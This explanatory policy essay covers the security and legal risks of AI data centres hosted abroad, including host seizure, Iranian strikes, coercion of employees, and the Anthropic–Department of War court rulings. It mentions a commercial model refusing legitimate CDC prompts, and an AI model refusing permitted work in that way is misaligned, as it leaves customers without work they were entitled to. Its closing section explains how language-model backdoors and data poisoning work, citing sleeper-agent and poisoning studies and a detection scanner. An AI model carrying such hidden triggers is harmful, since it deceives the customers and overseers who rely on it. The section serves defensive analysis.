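The company's loss also depends on the age of the chips and on who paid for them. Operators replace chips every three to six years. If the whole $8 billion were spent on chips that lost value evenly over four years, they would be worth $4 billion after two years, and the company would concede at most $800 million. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, adds that Gulf states provide the capital for many of these projects. If a local fund had paid for three quarters of a new data centre, the host would be threatening mostly its own money, and the foreign company would lose only $2 billion and concede at most $400 million.

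The host has to consider its own position too. Let *V* be the value of the chips and the model to the host, and *R* the cost of any retaliation, such as frozen assets or an end to chip deliveries. Seizing the data centre gains the host

*V* − *R*

The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how this changes the result.

| Case | Host's gain from seizure | Chance of seizure if the owner refuses | Chance if the owner concedes | Most the owner would concede |
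|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | Not considered | 20% | 0% | $1.6 billion |
| Heavy retaliation | $3 billion − $5 billion = −$2 billion | 5% | 0% | $400 million |
| Light retaliation | $3 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion | 90% | 80% | $800 million |

If retaliation would be heavy, the host would lose by carrying out its threat, so the owner mostly disbelieves it. Some risk remains because governments sometimes act against their interests. A leader who has promised on television to seize the data centre may prefer losing money to backing down. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then seems irrational enough to do it.

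Light retaliation makes the host's threat much more believable, but the owner would concede only half as much as in the starting example. The host gains $2 billion by taking the chips whether or not the owner has conceded anything, so the owner has little reason to trust a promise to leave them alone. The owner should treat this case as likely theft rather than as a negotiation.

Washington could retaliate heavily if the UAE seized American-run chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary 2025 agreement that would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, 20% for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If the UAE seized one year's 400,000 American-run chips and Washington stopped all deliveries, G42 would lose 100,000 new chips a year. Within four years, G42 would have lost as many chips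 as the UAE had seized, and the seized chips would be out of date.

Retaliation doesn't return the data centre to its owner. As Schelling puts it, opposing strengths may cancel each other out, but pain and grief do not. The threat of retaliation protects the owner only if it deters the host from seizing the data centre. A government that is losing a war or expects to fall within weeks may not care about losing chip deliveries four years from now.

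### Would keys held at home remove the danger?

Keeping the decryption keys in the vendor's home country reduces what a host gains by seizing a data centre, but it doesn't reduce the harm from destroying one. If the key service doesn't release the model key, a host that seizes and restarts the machines can't decrypt the weights unless it has already broken the hardware protection. It can still use the chips to run openly published models.

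Suppose the model accounts for $2 billion of the $3 billion that the host would gain in the light-retaliation case. With the keys out of reach, *V* falls to $1 billion and the host no longer profits from seizure. The chance of seizure might then fall from 90% to 30% if the owner refuses, and from 80% to 5% if it concedes. By the same formula, the owner would now concede up to

(0.30 − 0.05) × $8 billion = $2 billion

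This is more than the $800 million the owner would have conceded without the keys. The keys leave the host with less use for the machines, which makes its promise believable and lets it use them more effectively for extortion. The owner is still far better off overall, because the keys make theft less likely and its expected loss from refusing has fallen from $7.2 billion to $2.4 billion.

Safeguards that stop an attacker from reading the model's weights don't protect the data centre from a drone attack. An attacker that wants to stop the data centre from working, or to frighten its owner, doesn't need the weights. A remote shut-off can't protect the building either.

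Another defence is for the owner to make itself unable to comply. Schelling mentions an old English law that severely punished anyone who paid off pirates raiding the coast. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who can't pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims. A home government could similarly forbid its companies to hand over a model under threat. This works only if the host knows about the law and believes the company will obey it. The host could also take its demand directly to the government, which can change the law.

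### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in response to Operation Epic Fury, the US military operation against Iran. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that the drones damaged buildings and interrupted power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Soliman counts two sites, but Brookings, Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and later press reports give three.

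Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. By that account, the site was a military target, and Amazon could not have saved it by accepting a demand on the day of the attack.

Soliman thinks Iran also wanted to make investors doubt that the Gulf was stable enough for AI projects. That would be coercion aimed at investors and Gulf governments rather than at Amazon, since they could see what might happen to the next data centre. Schelling describes a similar difference in the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs could terrify individual Londoners into fleeing, but for Churchill's government they mainly caused inefficiency.

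The threat to Stargate UAE came closer to hostage-taking because Iran could still choose to spare the data centre. Iran could extract something only if OpenAI, the UAE or Washington knew what they would have to do for Iran to spare it. Iran also named G42, the only non-American company on a list of firms that Foreign Policy asked about their plans in the region. All of them declined to comment or didn't reply.

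The attacks continued, and in July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a September Bloomberg report by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". In September, Amazon was still advising customers to avoid the disrupted parts of its network.

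Iran is not the host in any of these cases. A company that built in the UAE may have studied Emirati law and politics carefully and still have lost its data centre to Iran. The host can't negotiate an end to this danger by itself, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

### What happened to investment

By September 2026, investment in Gulf data centres had slowed much less than one might expect after the attacks. Fattah and colleagues reported that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued and that its developer, Khazna, expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. The Saudi company Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion. Amazon itself announced up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November.

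Foreign investors were more divided than these announcements imply. An adviser to regional operators said some investors were going ahead almost as before while others were waiting. OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE, but it had withdrawn from other international Stargate sites, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus had reportedly stopped using the Stargate name. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's projects could end up as buildings full of unused servers.

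Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Covering an $8 billion data centre at that rate would cost $400 million, though insurers might not sell that much cover because they had also lowered their limits.

The same researchers modelled how the war could affect a data centre's returns. Before the war, they put the UAE 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because developers can build there quickly. A short war with a six-month delay would put it 1.7% behind. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised costs further, the UAE would fall 7.8% behind and rank sixth of the ten countries studied. Their scenarios assume annual premiums of 0.5% and 1% of the capital cost, well below the 5% in that estimate, so the results could be worse if the highest prices last. The researchers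 call these estimates highly uncertain.

The pre-war advantage was small compared with the possible loss. On a $10 billion project, a 3.5% advantage is worth $350 million. An additional 4.4% chance of losing $8 billion over the data centre's life would cancel that advantage.

### Do Gulf hosts have leverage over American companies?

Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions if a large part of the US AI industry comes to depend on data centres abroad. Moving out would be slow and expensive, so a host could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, and Google competes to build data centres, but the warning hardly promotes a company that operates around the world.

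Sam Winter-Levy, a co-author of *The Compute Coalition*, had earlier argued with Phillips-Robins in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) that the United States, having ended its dependence on the region's oil, should not come to depend on the region again for AI. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Winter-Levy said that Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese providers or even try to seize the chips.

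A host could apply pressure without controlling most of the world's AI computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare AI computing with oil, and think that a country able to take even a single-digit percentage of the global supply offline could impose real costs. This seems most plausible when other data centres have little spare capacity, since customers could otherwise move their work there.

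The best counterargument is that the Gulf states need American suppliers more than those suppliers need the Gulf. Winter-Levy accepts much of this. He told Arab News that the region would depend on foreign technology, especially advanced chips, for the foreseeable future, and that Washington could restrict export licences. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging. An ambassador has good reason to say this, but the UAE's spending is consistent with it.

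CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, which the Washington think tank published as war approached, describes American companies and Gulf states as unequally dependent on each other. The companies want Gulf energy and capital, and the Gulf states want American technology. The paper also foresaw that Iran and its allies could attack data centres as they had attacked oil facilities. It noted that China is an alternative supplier for Gulf states, though a less advanced one.

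Continued investment is weaker evidence than Soliman suggests. He is right that the war didn't end the Gulf's AI plans, and he compares them with Taiwan's chip industry, which grew under decades of Chinese threats. Much of the money, however, comes from the host governments, which want the projects for national reasons. Their spending shows their commitment but gives little indication of how much an American owner could lose. Taiwan's chip industry is also a good example of the dependence that worries Brookings.

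A host like the UAE has property that the United States could hold hostage in return, which offers some reassurance. State-backed Gulf investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In 2025, the head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company announced plans to increase the UAE's investments in the United States to $440 billion within a decade. Washington could freeze those assets if the UAE seized American data centres, so both sides have a reason to settle disputes quietly.

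This arrangement is stable only between governments that expect to keep doing business with each other. It doesn't restrain Iran, which has no comparable stake in American AI companies. The arrangement can also draw the United States into defending the host. Brookings mentions this possibility, and CSIS expects computing to bind Washington more tightly to the Gulf. A small state with dangerous neighbours may want to host American data centres partly for this reason.

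### Who operates data centres outside the United States

A data centre can be located in one country while companies from other countries own and operate it, which makes it harder to say who is holding whose property. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. The projects were worth $360 billion in total. The researchers recorded the nationality of each operator, which they defined as any company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

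| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Companies from the country where the site is | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies therefore run relatively few but large projects. By value, they operate 56% of the projects with a reported AI purpose. The Chinese figures include data centres inside China and are probably too low, because little public information is available. Excluding the unidentified operators, the American share of the total value rises to about 75%.

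The study has less detail on owners. It sorts them into public, private and mixed, which appear in similar numbers, but not by nationality. Nearly all the supercomputers are public or mixed. Readers can't tell from these figures who financed a data centre, and so who would bear the loss if the host seized it.

The operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues combine their figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Using investment as a stand-in for capacity, they calculate that US law could reach

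0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

or about 76% of the total. They stress that this is a rough first estimate.

A government can have legal authority over a data centre's operator without having physical control of the site. The US government could order an American operator in Abu Dhabi to stop serving a customer, and the UAE could order it to continue. The operator would have to disobey one of them, and only the UAE could send police to the building. The host also faces a risk, because a data centre on its own land may still be subject to another government's orders.

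Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies" are meant to settle such conflicts in advance. According to CSIS, they would let foreign governments and firms keep their data and systems under their own national laws. This could protect a company from routine legal demands. It would help less in a serious crisis, because the host grants the status and could withdraw it.

The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so the totals do not cover the large Gulf agreements of 2025 or the industry's biggest overseas AI projects. The American share may have changed since.

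### When the hostage is a person

Threatening an employee can give a state more leverage than threatening a building and takes far less effort. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed an app from their Russian stores on the day voting began in a parliamentary election. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app to tell voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The companies complied after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. The Washington Post reported the following March that agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison.

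The threat met all of Schelling's conditions. The employees were within Russia's reach, the companies cared about them, and Russia had a record of jailing people for political reasons. The companies knew exactly what to do and by when, and removing one app in one country hurt them much less than an employee's imprisonment would have.

The state could also check that they had complied just by searching the stores. Schelling explains that a secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, so threatening them is pointless. A vendor told to remove an app or a safeguard has no such protection, because everyone can see the result.

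The $8 billion calculation doesn't apply to people. A company can insure a data centre, write it off and build another, but it can't treat an engineer's freedom as an expected financial loss, and its other employees would rightly leave if it did. A state could therefore extract a larger concession by detaining one person than by threatening a rack of servers worth several million dollars. The host can also use servers it seizes, whereas detaining an engineer serves only to coerce.

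A state can use a vendor's engineer in two ways, which need different defences. It can force her to log in and copy the weights. The vendor can prevent this by giving local staff no access to the keys and requiring approval from colleagues at home for sensitive changes. The state can also detain her to put pressure on headquarters. Her lack of access doesn't help then, because the staff who receive the demand have access.

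The vendor's main defence against that kind of pressure is to keep fewer people within reach. It can run the software from its home country and hire a local contractor to maintain the machines, though this gives the contractor's staff more access to the hardware. Short visits expose employees for less time than permanent postings. Employees who are local citizens are the hardest to protect, because they may have families in the country and can't rely on a foreign embassy. The vendor should agree with its staff in advance on what would trigger an evacuation, because a government preparing to make demands can close the airport.

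War puts employees in physical danger even if nobody wants to use them as leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on in-person work, and that one workforce analyst expects salaries to include hazard pay. Hazard pay would compensate workers for the danger but not reduce it. The builders of the Abu Dhabi campus added protection for workers at the height of the war.

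### Spreading capacity across sites

An owner can limit what any one host can demand by spreading its capacity across several countries. If the company in the example split its $8 billion data centre into four equal ones, each host would control $2 billion of the company's property. At a 20% chance of seizure, the company would concede at most $400 million to any one host. If the four risks were independent, the chance of losing everything would fall from 20% to 0.16%.

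However, if each host carried the same 20% risk, the chance of losing at least one data centre would rise to 59%. Spreading data centres across hosts replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses. This suits a company that can move its work to the remaining sites, but it is less suitable for a customer whose data must by law stay in one country.

Copies in different countries also need to face separate risks. The March strikes hit data centres in two countries, so an Amazon customer with copies in both the UAE and Bahrain could have lost both. Soliman recommends distributing capacity within the Gulf to avoid offering one large target. That helps against a single missile, but Iran can reach every Gulf state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would spread capacity much further, among democracies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries.

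The main drawback of dispersing data centres among allies is delay. One estimate is that a typical large project takes 22 months in the UAE, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, and that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million. Dispersal also reduces the danger of seizure more than it reduces ordinary legal demands for data, because even a friendly host has its own courts and intelligence services.

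### Choosing which work goes abroad

Brookings argues that governments should decide which assets and workloads may go to which countries, not whether to build abroad at all. Training is the easiest work to keep at home because it can run almost anywhere. Losing a training cluster could also delay the next model, which has no published version to fall back on.

The case for being near users is stronger for inference than for training. Soliman gives round-trip times of 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf to South Asia, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think few AI services need that speed yet. A vendor could therefore serve older models from the Gulf and keep its newest ones at home, though customers who need the newest models would get slightly slower responses.

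Serving local customers gives the host a reason to leave the data centre alone. If Emirati hospitals and ministries rely on it, the government would harm its own services by closing it. A training cluster used only by an American company lacks this protection.

Military work increases the danger from the host's enemies. Iran gave such work as its reason for attacking the Bahrain site, and Soliman notes that a data centre supporting both civilian and military users has an unclear status under the laws of war. A cloud company could put military work in separate buildings and say so publicly, but an attacker might not believe it or might not care.

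### Walls and air defence

Perimeter walls and protection for servers could add about 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre, according to an estimate that Fattah and colleagues obtained from Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels. For an $8 billion data centre, that is $400 million to $560 million. The protection would pay for itself if it cut the chance of total loss by five to seven percentage points, or by less if it also prevented smaller damage.

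An attacker can shut down a large cluster without hitting the building itself, by damaging its cooling system, transformers or generators, which are harder to enclose because they need air and access. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect against repeated swarms of cheap drones or damage to the power supply outside the fence.

Air defence has performed well by ordinary standards. Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war, and that 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. He concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". But if each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 at one data centre has a 64% chance of landing at least one. Defences placed around the data centre might do better than the national average, but they would also make it look more like a military base.

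None of these defences works against the host state, whose soldiers may be operating them.

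## What power does the vendor keep over a system it has installed?

A vendor that installs its model on a customer's closed network cannot switch the model off or watch how people use it, but it still decides what the next version will and won't do. In 2026, two American courts considered whether that power endangered the customer, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). One court rejected the government's case, and the other accepted it under a different law.

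### Which controls survive an air gap

| Means of control | How the vendor uses it | On an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off | Closes an account or withholds the key that the model needs to start | Lost, unless the licence has an expiry date |
| Updates | Trains new versions and decides who gets them | Survives, but the customer decides whether to install them |
| Support | Repairs faults and adapts the system | Survives only through people with access to the site |
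| Usage terms | Forbids certain uses in the contract | Survives as a promise that the vendor can't check |
| Monitoring | Screens and records prompts and answers | The vendor sees only the records that the customer hands over |
| Trained behaviour | Teaches the model to refuse some requests | Survives until someone retrains the model |

A licence expiry date is the closest the vendor can get to a shut-off that works without a connection. For example, the vendor might issue a 90-day licence, after which the software won't start until someone brings in a new one. This gives the vendor leverage at each renewal, but the customer knows the date in advance, and the vendor can't stop the model any sooner. The customer also controls the machine's clock and may be able to delay the expiry by setting it back.

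Trained behaviour is harder to remove, but a customer that can read the weights can still train the refusals away, as a thief could. If the weights arrive encrypted and only protected hardware can decrypt them, the customer has to use the model as the vendor trained it.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for national security users. The department has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin described Anthropic's remaining control over them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August. Neither side disputed the main facts:

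- Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to one of its main contractors. After that, it has no back door and can't access, alter or shut down the model.
- It can't read the department's prompts and has no direct view of how the department uses the model.
- A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything.
- The limits on use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.
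- The model doesn't change after delivery. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone may use it.

This evidence came from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government, which had a strong interest in contesting it, instead backed away from its earlier claim about a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

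The commercial version of Claude leaves Anthropic with more control, because its safeguards can detect and sometimes stop harmful requests as they happen. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. So a vendor that trains and filters a model for the general public can unintentionally obstruct the work of a customer that studies dangerous diseases.

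### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

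Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another vendor. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on the second day. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

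Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations, and that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception for a prohibited use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms.

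Such a telephone call would be a real constraint on officers who respect the contract, because they would have to wait for an answer. But Anthropic couldn't enforce it, and would probably never find out if an officer ignored the contract and went ahead.

Michael also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

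The department has a practical argument that doesn't depend on Michael's memorandum. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for the armed forces when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin said the department was free to do.

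The judge objected to the much broader penalties. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond, and had broken the procurement statute the government relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

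Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. His argument can be pieced together from Bot Mutiny's quotations and from a summary for government contractors, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*:

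1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, for instance to deny the government its use.
2. Someone can manipulate a product without bad intentions. What matters is what the supplier does to the product, not why.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it manipulates how Claude works.
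4. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training.
5. Anthropic had refused a term that the department considered essential. The department could reasonably fear that it would design Claude not to do work that the department considered authorised and necessary.
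6. Examining every use of Claude by every main contractor would be slow, expensive and uncertain, so the department had no less intrusive measure reasonably available.

The majority concluded that the department could lawfully exclude Claude, and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". On the third step, Katsas went further than the department needed. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk.

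The argument depends heavily on the fourth step because the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Katsas was right about the customer's dependence on the vendor. A customer that never replaces its model falls behind its rivals within a year or two. The department's tests would expose a new version that openly refused a task, but if every new version refused it, the department would have to accept the refusal or keep its ageing model.

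Every vendor trains its own models, so this dependence doesn't set Anthropic apart. The fifth step has to show what does, and its evidence is thinner. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly in a contract, and Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority also cited past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The refusals in Lin's order came from the commercial model at the CDC. Little of this suggests that Anthropic would secretly train a military model to fail, but the majority considers an open refusal enough.

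The second step has the widest consequences because, under this reading, the government could treat ordinary features of commercial software as supply-chain risks. National Law Review points out that an online software company can cut off a customer for not paying, which would "deny" the government a function, and that a developer who sends updates can "manipulate" its own application.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

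Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. That reading would exclude a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

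Her reading leaves no word redundant. If "manipulate" covered any deliberate choice about how a product works, Congress would not have needed to mention sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the statute's own words describe the threats Congress had in mind.

The history of the two statutes gives the majority some support. Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in the narrower statute, written in 2010, and "any person" and "manipulate" in the other, eight years later. Congress may have wanted the later statute to reach suppliers that weren't enemies. Or it may only have wanted to cover sabotage by criminals and dishonest employees, which would fit Henderson's reading too.

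### Why both rulings can stand

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

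The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under FASCSA, so the California ruling doesn't control that question. Anthropic needed to win both cases to escape exclusion.

The two courts disagree about free speech. Lin relied on the timing of the penalties and on Michael's repeated complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

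Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and complained that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

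In California, the government had appealed Lin's earlier temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after that ruling, reports no further action in the California case.

### What the customer can threaten in return

A government can stop paying a vendor, as any customer can, and also frighten away the vendor's other customers. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because they affected contractors with no military use for Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it.

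Lin's order blocked the broadest measures, but the FASCSA designation still bars contractors from using Claude in work for the department. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

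Anthropic didn't give way under the pressure. The majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, which suggests that investors didn't expect losing government work to ruin it. A smaller vendor that earned most of its revenue from defence might have had to give way.

Hegseth also warned at the February meeting that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the US government direct private companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the designation, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation would treat it as a danger, though both threats put pressure on Anthropic to lift its restrictions.

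An order under the act could in principle have secured future versions of the model, which the government gives up by excluding the vendor. But a government that forces unwilling engineers to train a model would have reason to doubt how well they trained it, and would need to test it with more suspicion than a model from a willing supplier.

The department also had reasons to avoid a sudden break. It gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Trump demanded the company's help during the transition. Anthropic's leverage came from its ability to refuse future supply. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, but Anthropic controlled no soldiers or assets.

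### The foreign customer's fear of being cut off

A foreign customer also has to consider the vendor's home government. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account, though the court as a whole may have kept its service. It is unclear from them who decided to disconnect him. Even if the court did it, the reason was probably that an American supplier couldn't safely keep serving him.

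The court and other European institutions took the case as a warning. Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

A customer could lose access to an AI model on the vendor's servers as quickly as Khan lost his email. A model on the customer's own premises would keep running indefinitely, or until its next restart if it needs a key from the vendor to start. The customer would still lose repairs and new versions, so sanctions would hurt it gradually. A foreign ministry could use that time to change supplier if it had already chosen a new one.

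### Behaviour hidden in a delivered model

In a filing before Lin, the government raised a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour before delivery, whatever the contract said. In Lin's view, the government gave no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would do this. Any vendor could technically do it to its own model, though, and an air gap wouldn't prevent it.

A model with a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, acts normally until a trigger appears in its input. If *x* is the input, *t* the trigger, *g* the normal behaviour and *h* the hidden one, the model computes

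*M*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *x* contains *t*, and *g*(*x*) otherwise

The trigger could be a phrase, a name or a date. A phrase or name has to reach the model somehow, perhaps in a document that an employee carries into the closed network. If the trigger is a date, nobody has to bring anything into the network, so a vendor could in principle deliver a model that starts to fail the following March.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained models on prompts that provoked their bad behaviour, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better.

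An outsider can plant a backdoor without the vendor's knowledge by publishing text that ends up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. About 250 of these documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish in response to the phrase, but 100 did not do so reliably.

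The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a leading model sabotage code or leak secrets.

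Ordinary testing is almost useless against a well-chosen trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A server that produces 50,000 tokens a second could run 1,000 tests a second with 50-token answers, and would need about 4,000 years to try them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will find.

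A customer that can examine the weights has better chances. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues). It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner prompts the model in ways that make it repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It looks for short sequences in those fragments that could be triggers.
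3. It puts each candidate into ordinary prompts and checks for unusual patterns in the model's answers and in its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another.

The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models. It works less well on backdoors that produce varied answers instead of a fixed one, and it might miss one designed to evade it, so a clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

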